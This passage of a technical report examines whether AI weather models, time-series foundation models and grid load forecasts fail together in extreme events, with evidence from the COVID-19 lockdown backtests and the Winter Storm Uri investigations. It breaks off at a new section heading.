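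Some of that correlation would exist between any good forecasters. If three forecasters each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three have the same large error, though none reasoned badly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, so the comparison between people and models is only rough. All three models are also from an older generation.

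### Weather models that learned from the same past

Operators with separate load models may still share a weather forecast. Physics-based weather models calculate how air, heat and moisture move, while AI weather models learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that reconstructs past weather from observations and a physical model. If training on the same record causes shared errors, they should be visible in these AI models.

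*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECMWF's AIFS became the first AI weather model in regular operational use in February 2025. AI models are therefore unlikely to have caused the temperature errors in Uri or Elliott, but they could contribute to errors in Fern and later storms.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with three AI models from different laboratories: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from Fudan University. They counted a 2020 value as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. Across all land outside Antarctica, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and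 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can produce many of these because each grid cell counts separately.

Averaged over all weather, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times. In record-breaking heat and cold, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at almost every lead time. The AI forecasts were too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. A 2018 test showed the same pattern.

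### Why they were all too mild

The training objective may be part of the explanation, along with the cap. Developers usually train single-forecast AI models to minimise squared or absolute error, which rewards forecasts near the middle of the possible outcomes. HRES instead calculates one way the weather could develop, which may be extreme.

In the hypothetical region from the theory section, load is 30,000 MW at 20°F, 31,500 MW at 15°F and 34,000 MW at 10°F. If tomorrow morning is equally likely to be 20°F or 10°F, a model that minimises squared error forecasts the average, 15°F. If 10°F arrives, the temperature forecast is five degrees too warm and the load forecast based on it is 2,500 MW too low. Every model with the same training goal and the same information will make the same error that morning. Even averaged over the two outcomes, the load forecast is 500 MW too low, because load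 rises more per degree of cooling at lower temperatures.

For the same reason, it is hard to judge models on extreme days alone. On the mornings that turned out to be 10°F, the forecast of 15°F was too warm every time, even though it was right on average. Testing only on extreme days also never penalises a model for predicting records that don't happen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report further tests that count false alarms, in which HRES still did better.

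Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert et al., 2026), which complicates the result. The paper compared HRES and three AI models on the same cases from 2022, with forecasts made one to ten days ahead. This time the third AI model was Microsoft's Aurora. The table gives the percentage of records that each model failed to forecast.

| Model | Heat records missed | Cold records missed | Wind records missed |
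|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 49% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 70% | 91% |
| Aurora | 73% | 65% | 90% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 94% | 96% |

HRES correctly forecast more records partly because it forecast more records overall. It predicted about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, and 65% of those predictions were false alarms, compared with 29% for Aurora. When Biegert and colleagues used a score that penalises false alarms heavily, the AI models scored better at longer lead times. That score may not suit a grid operator worried about load shedding, for whom a missed cold record is probably worse than a false alarm.

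These miss rates also limit how often all three models could have failed together. GraphCast caught about 9% of the wind records, Aurora 10% and Pangu-Weather 4%, so all three must have missed at least 77%, even if no two caught the same record. Independent misses at these rates would give 79%, so this much joint failure is not evidence of correlation. For cold records, the miss rates alone only show that all three models missed between 29% and 65%, and independence would give 43%.

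### Do different laboratories' models err alike?

For each place and time, Zhang and colleagues noted whether each model had forecast a record, and they found a positive correlation for every pair of AI models. They conclude that the models tend to make errors on the same events, but the correlation mixes shared errors with shared successes. Two perfect models would correlate perfectly on this measure, since both would forecast every record.

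Garg and colleagues ran ten AI weather models from 30 start dates across the four seasons and measured each forecast's errors against ERA5. Their main variable was the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard description of the large-scale weather pattern. The average correlation between two models' error maps was about 0.51 one day ahead and about 0.60 seven days ahead.

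For temperature near the ground, which matters more to a grid operator, Garg and colleagues calculated that averaging the ten models' one-day-ahead forecasts leaves about 56% of their mean squared error. If the errors were independent and of similar size, 10% would remain. An operator that averaged all ten models would thus reduce its typical temperature error by about a quarter, rather than the two thirds expected with independent errors.

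The shared error may not come from the shared training data, because all ten models also started from the same estimate of the atmosphere. Small errors in that estimate grow in any forecast because the atmosphere is chaotic, so a physics-based model with the same starting point would probably share part of the error. Garg and colleagues deliberately left physics-based models out, so their experiment can't separate the two causes. It does suggest that choosing a different type of neural network adds little variety, since models of the same type had more similar errors only in weather features smaller than about 800 km.

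Garg and colleagues' results for two winter storms in this report, Uri and Elliott, are more worrying because all ten models understated the extreme cold. In forecasts made five days ahead, the error grew by between 0.34 and 0.56 standard deviations for each further standard deviation of cold, relative to what is normal for the place and season. In heatwaves, it grew by at most about 0.28. AIFS had almost no error of this kind in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, but its error grew by about 0.44 in both winter storms, so a model that forecasts extreme heat well may still forecast extreme cold badly.

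Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing learned models failing together in a real grid emergency, but it probably exaggerates the danger for day-ahead forecasts. Error generally grows with lead time, so it should be smaller one day ahead than five. Garg and colleagues also looked only at places where the weather turned out to be extreme, which makes even a good forecast look too mild. Zhang and colleagues gave a more favorable account of Uri in a May 2026 talk, citing earlier case studies in which AI models forecast the storm well, though the models did worse than HRES on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. Both accounts of Uri may be right, since a model can predict when and where the cold will arrive and still underestimate its severity.

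### AI forecasts that held up beyond the record

Many weather centres now issue ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. In the example above, half the members of a good ensemble would be near 20°F and half near 10°F, and the operator would see the danger that a single forecast of 15°F hides. Newer AI models also produce ensembles, and these have done much better on record-breaking events.

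*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of record temperatures were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. The AI ensembles also did better on scores that penalise false alarms. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble at forecasting whether a record would occur.

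A fairly simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16% by the same measure, although the AI ensembles still led on the other scores. Many of its misses therefore occurred because its range of forecast outcomes was too narrow, a fault that weather centres already know how to reduce.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, extended the comparison to cold and wind, using four AI ensembles and forecasts two to ten days ahead. They also tested whether the AI models lost their advantage as the weather exceeded the old record by larger margins, where a soft cap should hurt their forecasts most. For heat, the advantage grew. For cold, the AI ensembles stayed ahead at almost every lead time and margin, but for wind, their advantage shrank with larger margins and longer lead times.

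The cold result is the most relevant to winter storms, and it is encouraging, but it comes from a single year and a coarse grid. The grid's cells are up to about 170 km across, which smooths out local extremes. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that changing the reference dataset, which they treated as the truth, could reverse the ranking of single-forecast models.

*Beyond the record* and the study by Wessel and colleagues weaken the claim that a model can't forecast weather more extreme than its training data. So does *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which corrected each model's forecasts statistically before comparing them. After the correction, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative about extremes than HRES in most settings. A model whose forecasts of record cold are always slightly too mild can still be useful if its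 users know how to correct the error.

One reason may be that record weather in one place is often ordinary somewhere else, and a weather model learns from the whole globe. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms in other regions. A load model trained on one utility's last three winters has no examples from other regions to learn from.

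None of these ensemble results measures how often different AI ensembles miss the same record. But the figures from Wessel and colleagues imply that at most 17% of the heat records were missed by both WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen. If their misses were independent, that share would be between about 1% and 4%. Even 17% is far below the miss rate of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble. An operator may therefore reduce its risk more by planning for the cold end of an ensemble than by buying a second single forecast from another laboratory.

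### General-purpose models for demand

Load and sales forecasting may be moving towards shared models too. General-purpose time-series models such as TimesFM and Chronos are each trained on series from many fields. A utility or retailer can then use one to forecast its own demand, with or without further training on its own data. If many organisations adopted the same model, they would come close to the monoculture that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe.

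So far, tests on energy data give operators mixed reasons to switch to these models. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) tested several of them on load, wind and solar power without further training. Average errors ranged from 7.7% to over 14%, which the paper considers far too high for running a grid. *FETS Benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier comparison on electricity prices in five European markets, in which models built for the task beat every general-purpose model used without further training. It also cites a test on household load in which general-purpose models matched neural networks trained only on that data.

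A large model's performance in unusual conditions probably depends on what its training data included. The experiments in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) suggest that performance without further training is highly sensitive to how closely new data resemble the training data. On two years of daily electricity use, a small dedicated network beat even a general-purpose model that had received further training. If a lockdown or a deep freeze resembles nothing in the large model's training data, every organisation that uses the model unchanged has the same weakness. If the data include similar disruptions from other countries or industries, though, the shared model could do better than a local one.

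Average errors don't show which of these is more likely, or whether different general-purpose models make large errors on the same days. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) compares four general-purpose models with four task-specific ones on day-ahead load, and such a comparison has most of what is needed to find out. Researchers would have to keep each model's signed error for each day and compare how strongly the errors correlate on ordinary days and on the most unusual ones. They would also need to include a simple regression in the same test to see how much of the correlation comes from days that are hard for any model.

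## Backtests on electricity demand during the COVID-19 lockdowns

In March 2020 many governments closed offices, shops and schools within a few weeks of each other. Researchers have since run many load models on data from those months. They usually start with a frozen model, which is not updated after training, and then test ways to repair it.

### What lockdown did to load

Colelli (2021) puts the average fall in European electricity demand during the first lockdowns at 10–15%. The fall varied widely between countries. *Power and the Pandemic* (2020), which covers 58 countries and regions, estimates an average reduction from March to May of 15% in India but only 2% in Australia. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (Ruan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that daily peak demand in the US in April was on average 8% lower than it would have been without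 the pandemic. The reduction was just over 10% in the Midwest and New York and about 3% in Texas.

The lockdowns also changed when people used electricity. Load rose later and more gently in the morning because fewer people were commuting. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compares two weekdays in Boston with similar weather. Load had two clear peaks on 20 March 2019, but on 20 March 2020 it was fairly flat, with a small peak in the early evening. *Changes in electricity demand pattern in Europe due to COVID-19 shutdowns* (2020) reports that the weekly pattern also shifted, with weekdays in France and Italy coming to look like ordinary Saturdays.

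A model whose only inputs are the date and the temperature can't detect a lockdown's effect on demand. Most load models also use recent load, which reflected the change a day late. Even with that input, they could still make errors. A model trained on normal weeks has learned how much load rises from Sunday to Monday when workplaces reopen. During lockdown it still added that rise to Sunday's load, although most workplaces stayed shut.

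### How far frozen models missed

The most detailed backtest is in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), by Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, three researchers at the French utility EDF. They started from a generalised additive model (GAM), the type of model EDF mainly relies on. A GAM adds up separate effects, such as a curve for temperature and another for the time of year, and learns their shapes from data. The researchers fitted one GAM for each half-hour of the day to French load from January 2012 to August 2019.

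Between September 2019 and mid-March 2020, the generalized additive model's mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 1.39%. It rose to 4.83% in the first month of lockdown, then fell to 3.12% between mid-April and early June. The backtests used measured temperatures instead of forecast ones, so errors in weather forecasts can't explain the increase. At the start of lockdown, every model tested forecast too much load, except a deliberately low one that treated every day as a Saturday.

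Ruan, Yu and colleagues tested three other types of model on electricity demand in New York City, before 21 March 2020 and from then until the end of June. Errors rose from 3.10% to 8.63% for a neural network, from 2.84% to 8.20% for a random forest (an average of many decision trees), and from 4.54% to 10.79% for a support vector machine. A model that did not account for the lockdown at all would probably have errors of roughly this size. If load falls from 100 to 91, a forecast of 100 is about 10% too high.

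More advanced networks had trouble too. In *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting*, Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues (2023) compared three on Portugal's national load: N-BEATS, a deep stack of simple layers; an LSTM, which carries a memory along a sequence; and a TCN, which slides filters over the sequence. Their day-ahead errors for 2019 were 2.00%, 2.09% and 2.24%, respectively. The researchers then trained the same designs on data from 2009 to 2018 and tested them on data from 2020. Each model received the latest seven or ten days of load before every forecast, but its parameters stayed fixed.

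Errors increased markedly in spring and summer, especially for N-BEATS and the LSTM. The TCN lost much less accuracy, possibly because it had fitted the old patterns less closely. A utility that chose its model based on 2019 accuracy would have picked one of the two whose errors grew most. None of the models used weather data, so unusual temperatures may explain part of the difference in error between the years.

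In the broadest of these backtests, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network of the same design for each of 12 regions in the US and Europe, using data from 2018 and 2019, and tested the networks on the first half of May 2020. The errors ranged from 6.6% in Boston to 22.7% in France and averaged 11.4%, compared with a typical 2–4% before the pandemic.

Much of the 22.7% error for France probably comes from the network itself. The error is well above the fall in demand, and the frozen GAM had an average error of 3.12% for France over a period that includes the same two weeks. Backtests like these are good evidence that lockdown made frozen models worse, but the size of the error depends heavily on which model the researchers froze.

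### Updating the model

Obst and colleagues' first repair uses a Kalman filter, a method for revising estimates as each new observation arrives. It leaves the shapes of the GAM's curves alone and rescales them with ten factors. After each day the filter adjusts these factors:

*new factors = old factors + gain × (actual load − forecast load)*

The gain determines how strongly the filter reacts to an error and is larger when the factors are more uncertain. The static version assumes the factors never change, so every past day counts equally, and thirty days of lockdown carry little weight against the roughly 3,000 days since January 2012. A dynamic version lets the factors drift a little each day, so it reacts faster.

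The researchers also tried a reset in which they sharply raised the uncertainty on the first day of lockdown, which makes the gain large. In a simplified static filter with a single factor, such a reset would move the factor about halfway to its new value after one day and 90% of the way after nine.

The table gives the MAPE of the main versions. A dash means that the method only applies once lockdown has begun.

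| Forecast for France | Before lockdown | First month | Mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Static Kalman filter | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Dynamic Kalman filter with reset | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned GAM | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| GAM corrected with Italian data only | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| GAM treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
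| Blend of all forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Lockdown added about 3.4 percentage points to the frozen model's error in the first month. The dynamic filter removed about a third of that increase without the reset and about 60% with it. From mid-April, the filter's error was close to normal. Recovery therefore took about a month, although customers' behaviour had also settled by then, which made demand easier to forecast.

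Someone had to supply the date of the reset, which is easy when a government announces a lockdown but harder when a change has no official starting date. In those cases, the more modest result of the filter without a reset is probably the better guide to expected performance.

Fine-tuning, the second repair, takes 50 to 100 small steps from the old coefficients towards values that fit the new data. It worked almost as well as the filter with a reset. Only the coefficients for recent load changed noticeably. The one for Mondays fell most and the one for Saturdays rose, which fits the explanation that the frozen model was still applying the old weekly rhythm.

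Retraining on recent data helped little. When Chen and colleagues retrained their networks on data from mid-February to the end of April 2020, the average error across the 12 regions fell only from 11.4% to 11.3%, and it rose in seven of them. The retrained networks did much better in the first test week than in the second, a sign that they had fitted a few weeks of data too closely. In New York City, updating three models with new observations changed their errors by at most 0.1 percentage points. A utility that relied only on retraining after a shock might have seen no improvement for months.

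### Borrowing from Italy, and from a bad model

Updating a model can't help on the first day of a lockdown, because there is no new data yet. But Italy had entered a national lockdown on 9 March, about a week before France, so Obst and colleagues used Italian data to adjust their French model. They fitted a similar model to Italian load and measured how its coefficients changed during the lockdown. They then scaled those changes by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added them to the French model.

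On 16 and 17 March, this forecast had a root mean squared error (which gives large misses more weight) of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the frozen GAM and 2,674 MW for the filter with a reset. But Italian consumption recovered faster than French consumption, and from mid-April the Italian correction alone made the forecast about twice as bad as no correction. Combined with fine-tuning on French data, the correction did about as well as the other repairs.

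The researchers then blended their forecasts, giving more weight to those that had recently improved the result. Without the Saturday forecast, the blend's error in the first month was 3.01%, worse than the best single model's. Adding the Saturday forecast reduced it to 2.54%, although that forecast was the worst on its own. It was too low while the others were too high, so the errors partly cancelled, which could not have happened if every model had over-forecast. Littlewood and Miller's formula allows for this kind of benefit when two methods have trouble in different ways.

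All of these methods have some benefit of hindsight, since the researchers designed them after seeing how lockdown affected demand. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) uses the most hindsight, in a model it calls an oracle, which receives a variable marking lockdown weeks from a record compiled later. The variable lowered errors for spring 2020 in France and Germany, but in France another model in the comparison still had the lowest average error.

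A forecasting competition held in early 2021 was a fairer test of adaptive methods. Entrants forecast the load of an undisclosed place with about a million inhabitants, one day ahead, for 30 days. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes the winning entry, which used the same family of methods as the Kalman filter. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021) describes the third-placed entry, which continually reweighted a large set of models. These results support constant updating, but the competition took place almost a year after the first lockdown, so it doesn't test how accurate a model is in the first week of one.

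### Measuring how much people move

Another approach is to give the model an input that changes during a lockdown. Google and Apple used phone data to publish daily figures on how much people were driving, using public transport and going to work. Chen and colleagues added these figures to their networks. With the same training period as the retrained networks, the average error fell from 11.3% to 5.4%.

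They then divided the 12 regions into four groups and trained the networks in each group together. The networks in a group shared their first three layers, which learned how movement relates to load in general, and kept separate final layers for local differences. The forecast for Chicago could therefore draw on data from Seattle, for example, even if the two cities were easing restrictions at different times. The average error fell to 3.1%, about the level operators reached before the pandemic, but the test covered only two weeks, and a longer one might have shown larger errors.

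Ruan, Yu and colleagues found a smaller gain in New York City, where a correction based on mobility data cut the three models' errors by 25% to 39%. They fitted this correction to errors from the lockdown itself. A correction based on electricity prices also helped all three models, so part of the improvement probably came just from learning that load was lower.

How useful such data is also depends on how well it matches the customers. Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, used pedestrian counters on Melbourne's streets to help forecast the load of 13 nearby building complexes. The best model included the counts for only five of the complexes, where they reduced the error by 3% to 23% in almost every period.

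### Learning continuously

The Melbourne study mainly compares ways of updating forecasting models. Prabowo and colleagues trained each model on the first three months of a complex's data, then froze some models and updated others after every hourly reading (online learning). A network that keeps adjusting to the latest data can lose what it learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting). Continual learning methods are designed to prevent this, and the researchers tested one of them, FSNet.

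FSNet was the most accurate method for 12 of the 13 complexes, with errors about 35% lower on average than those of the next best method. The gap was largest where the next best model was frozen. At one complex, the average error of a frozen XGBoost model rose from 4.8 kilowatt-hours (kWh) before the first lockdown to 21.2 kWh during it, while FSNet's fell from 4.1 to 2.2 kWh.

At nine complexes, the best updating model had its largest errors before the pandemic, so Prabowo and colleagues concluded that lockdown periods were easier to forecast. Load did vary less when the buildings were emptier. But they measured errors in kWh, not as percentages, so lower consumption would reduce the errors even if forecasts were no better relative to load. The pre-pandemic period also includes the months when the updating models had been trained on the least data.

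Complex 8, which the study describes in most detail, appears to be unusual. The frozen tree models' forecasts for it were off by about 190 kWh during the first lockdown, while its median load over three years was only 121 kWh. A model trained on ordinary load would be unlikely to over-forecast by that much even if the load fell to zero, so the load probably rose sharply. Load in some buildings may therefore have moved against the general trend, and such differences would partly cancel in a city-wide total.

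### Did live forecasts do as badly?

Grid operators update their models, and their staff can override a forecast. EDF's experts had to correct the company's forecasts in the first weeks of lockdown. In *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2021) collected the day-ahead forecasts of the seven US market operators and calculated the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) for each month.

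| Grid operator | April 2019 | April 2020 | May 2019 | May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISO (California) | 2.8% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 6.0% |
| MISO (Midwest) | 1.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| ISO-NE (New England) | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| NYISO (New York) | 3.1% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| PJM (eastern US) | 2.3% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| SPP (central US) | 3.8% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| ERCOT (Texas) | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
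| Mean | 2.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 3.1% |

The mean error rose by about half a percentage point in April and 0.7 points in May, then returned to the 2019 level by June. The contrast with the backtests is clearest in New York, where Chen and colleagues' frozen network had an error of 12.9% in the first half of May, while the operator's forecasts had an error of 2.0% over the whole month. The difference was much smaller in California, where the network's error was 8.5% and the operator's was 6.0%.

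Most restrictions began in the second half of March 2020, so monthly averages can hide large forecast errors in the first week. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) examined the four weeks after stay-at-home orders and found larger forecast errors than a year earlier in both New York and Florida. The errors soon shrank in New York, but not in Florida during the study period. The problem was worse in northern Italy, where Europe's first lockdown began. *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021) reports that the grid operator Terna's average error was about four times its normal level during the pandemic.

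Live forecasts clearly got worse during the lockdowns, but in the US they did much better than most frozen models. A backtest that leaves a model untouched for three months measures how the model would perform without its operators' intervention, so it overstates the error a control room would have faced after the first few weeks.

### Were these errors joint?

The direction of the errors is fairly clear. Chen and colleagues found that their frozen networks consistently forecast too much load across the 12 regions, which were on two continents. The networks all had the same design, so this is a better test of similar models than of independent ones. But quite different models also forecast too much load in France, and in theory any model whose forecasts are based on offices being open would do the same.

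The evidence from live forecasts is weaker. Six of the seven US operators had larger errors in April 2020 than in April 2019, and the same six did in May. If increases and decreases were equally likely and independent across operators, at least six of the seven would show an increase in a given month about 6% of the time. That is suggestive, but MAPE doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, and a monthly average can't show whether operators had large errors on the same days.

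On the days Chen and colleagues sampled, the German forecast was 3.51% too low in April 2019 and 2.49% too high in April 2020. The error shrank, but it now had the same sign as the error in California, where the forecast went from 1.28% to 5.39% too high. An unsigned average would hide the change of sign in Germany.

Ruan, Yu and colleagues calculated correlations between US regions for changes in peak demand, not for forecast errors. The changes in California and Texas differed from those in the other regions. Since a frozen model's error during lockdown is roughly the fall in demand, the errors of frozen models in those two states would probably have been less correlated with errors elsewhere. An operator's live error is what remains after staff and software have corrected for the fall, and its correlation with a neighbour's error could be much lower.

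None of these studies reports how strongly different operators' daily errors correlated. Researchers could calculate this without much difficulty from the hourly load and day-ahead forecasts that US and European operators publish.

Lockdowns began on different dates, which also limited how closely the errors could coincide. Forecasters in places that locked down later could learn from places that had locked down earlier, as the French experiment with Italian data shows. A winter storm that crosses several grids in two days leaves much less time to learn from other regions.

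### What the misses cost

Forecasts that are too high mainly cost money, and the fall in demand had already left more plants idle than usual. Ruan, Wu and colleagues cite a report by California's grid operator, which found that the stay-at-home order had not affected reliability. They also found that congestion on power lines in New England and New York cost less in May and June 2020 than a year earlier, and they saw no consistent rise in unexpected plant shutdowns in the two markets with data.

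Low demand itself also caused technical problems. *System operations impact of COVID-19: European perspective*, from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, lists high voltages, congestion and forecast errors among the effects in Europe. Better forecasts would have given operators more time to prepare, but voltages would still have risen because lightly loaded power lines tend to push voltage up.

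## What the Winter Storm Uri investigations attribute to forecasts

Winter Storm Uri, in February 2021, left Texas and its neighbours with far too few power plants, whereas the lockdowns had left grid operators with more than they needed. Commentators often cite the storm as a failure of models in weather unlike any in their data. The official record partly supports this for the forecasts planners made the previous autumn, but gives little support for blaming the forecasts operators used during the storm.

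### The storm and the blackouts

Temperatures in Texas began to fall below freezing on 8 February. In the first week, ice stopped wind turbines and some plants ran short of gas, but ERCOT and SPP, the grid operator for the central US, still had enough power. Much colder air arrived on 14 February, and that evening ERCOT served a record winter load of almost 70,000 MW. Many of its plants failed overnight, and at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February ERCOT ordered its first 1,000 MW of load shedding. Supply fell so far behind demand that operators had nine minutes to stop protective equipment from disconnecting about 17,000 MW more generation, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. By 7 p.m. they had ordered 20,000 MW of load shedding, and power cuts continued for nearly three days.

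FERC and NERC's joint report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), states that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable in ERCOT from the morning of 15 February to the early afternoon of 17 February, including plants that were already out before the storm. ERCOT shed up to 20,000 MW of load, SPP shed up to 2,718 MW, and MISO shed up to 700 MW in its southern region, MISO South, because it was short of power there. These maximums, which came at different times, add up to 23,418 MW, the largest deliberate load shedding in US history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

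### A worst case taken from 2011

In its seasonal assessment of 5 November 2020, ERCOT (2020) forecast a normal winter peak of 57,699 MW and an extreme peak of 67,208 MW. ERCOT later estimated in a backcast that demand would have peaked at 76,819 MW without load shedding, which is 33% above the normal forecast and 14% (about 9,600 MW) above the extreme one.

ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2021), an edition issued two months after the assessment, describes the method behind these numbers. ERCOT divides its area into eight weather zones and fits separate linear regressions for each, using data from January 2015 to August 2020. The candidate inputs include temperature, its square and its cube, wind, cloud cover and calendar variables. Like TVA, ERCOT then runs past weather through the fitted equations, but it uses only 15 years. It calculates the normal winter peak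 by averaging the highest hourly demand from each of the 15 winters. In the Coast zone, these peaks ranged from 15,240 MW with 2005 weather to 18,456 MW with 2018 weather, and averaged 16,624 MW.

ERCOT based the extreme case in the 2020–21 assessment on a single winter, 2011, adjusted for economic growth. The regression is a learned model, but ERCOT's choice of 2011 as a severe enough worst case was a planning assumption that a more accurate regression could not have corrected.

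ERCOT's tests of its regressions wouldn't have exposed the problem either. ERCOT fitted the regressions on a random 60% of the data, chose among them using another 30%, and tested the chosen ones on the remaining 10%. Because the split was random, the test data came from the same winters as the fitting data, so a model could pass without ever forecasting a morning colder than those it was fitted on.

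ERCOT's normal winter forecast had been far too low in several earlier winters. Slides from NERC compare that forecast with the actual peak for 2011 to 2021. The actual peak was about 25% higher in 2011, 2014 and 2018, and 26% higher in 2021, when load shedding reduced the recorded peak. In five of the other seven winters, it was slightly below the forecast. A forecast that averages mild and cold winters will be close in the mild ones and far too low in the cold ones. NERC's comparison uses a forecast that already subtracts the demand of customers who agree to cut their use in an emergency. Adding a quarter to that forecast for 2020–21 gives about 68,700 MW, so ERCOT's extreme case was a fair estimate for another winter like 2011 or 2018, but Uri was worse than those.

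Planners conventionally define an extreme case as the load that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in any one winter, so demand should pass it about once a decade. Andrew Dessler, an atmospheric scientist at Texas A&M University, told S&P Global (2021) that ERCOT had made a "huge mistake" by not modelling a storm as severe as Uri. He rated the 2011 storm as a one-in-10-year event and Uri as a one-in-75-year event. On his estimate for Uri, a 15-year weather record had only an 18% chance of containing such a storm.

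ERCOT (2022) forecast a normal peak of 67,398 MW for the winter of 2022–23, after 2021 had been added to the record. This was slightly above the old extreme case. One very cold winter among 15 would raise the average by only about 1,300 MW, so growth in demand and changes to the model probably explain most of the increase in the normal forecast.

### Three operators, three methods, one direction

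SPP and MISO built their extreme cases in other ways, and demand exceeded theirs too.

| Winter peak (MW) | ERCOT | SPP | MISO South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal forecast | 57,699 | 42,062 | 28,459 |
| Extreme forecast | 67,208 | 44,452 | 29,562 |
| Estimated demand without emergency cuts | 76,819 | 47,000 | 30,977 |
| Demand above extreme forecast | 14.3% | 5.7% | 4.8% |

SPP had no statistical model of extreme load, so it added about 5% to its normal forecast. MISO measured how much the highest summer load had varied over the past 30 years and applied that spread to winter. Southern summers are hot every year, so the spread was small, and MISO South's extreme winter case was only 3.9% above the normal one. Winter load there varies much more because of electric heating.

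The three extreme cases had the same error although they shared no software, and only ERCOT's was based on weather from an actual cold winter. FERC and NERC blame records with many mild southern winters and very few cold ones, in which the load from resistance heating hardly appears. That explanation fits ERCOT's regressions well but the other two cases less well, because a flat 5% and a summer spread would have missed a freeze no matter how many cold winters were on record.

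### The forecasts made days ahead

Short-term forecasts were much more accurate. The table gives the error in each operator's forecast of its peak on 15 February; a minus sign means the forecast was too low.

| Forecast made on | ERCOT | MISO South | SPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | −9.0% | −17.9% | about −4% |
| 11 February | −4.6% | −15.2% | −2.8% |
| 12 February | −4.1% | −12.5% | −2.6% |
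| 14 February | −0.05% | −1.2% | +3.0% |

Three to five days ahead, all three operators' load forecasts were too low, and MISO South's first forecast fell short by about 5,500 MW. By the day before, the forecasts were no longer all too low. Only backcasts could show whether weather forecasts or load models caused the early errors.

Staff deserve some of the credit for the forecasting. ERCOT normally uses one load model for a whole day, but from the week of 7 February its staff switched between several models for different hours. ERCOT also had forecasts from two weather vendors. At SPP, a team that assesses uncertainty warned the control room that the load forecasts for the week of 14 February might be too low.

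ERCOT's error of 0.05%, about 40 MW, must understate the true error. Hartley, Medlock and Hung point out in *The Texas Deep Freeze of February 2021* that nobody measured true demand during the blackouts. If ERCOT made its backcast with models similar to those it used for the forecast, the two would agree even where both were wrong. Appeals to save power may also have lowered the load against which SPP's error is measured. Still, even a 3% error in ERCOT would have been about 2,300 MW, far less than the 20,000 MW of load shedding.

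The low early forecasts may have kept some plants from buying gas, but the grid operators still began preparing before the storm arrived. Standard next-day gas trading takes place only on business days, and Monday 15 February was a public holiday. A gas plant that had its orders by early Friday could buy fuel for the long weekend more easily than one that received them day by day. MISO South's forecast was still more than 12% too low on Friday 12 February, but MISO didn't rely on it alone. On 11 February it called up about 5,500 MW of slow-starting plants in the south, and two days later it called up the rest. SPP also began scheduling plants early on 11 February.

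### Why the plants stopped

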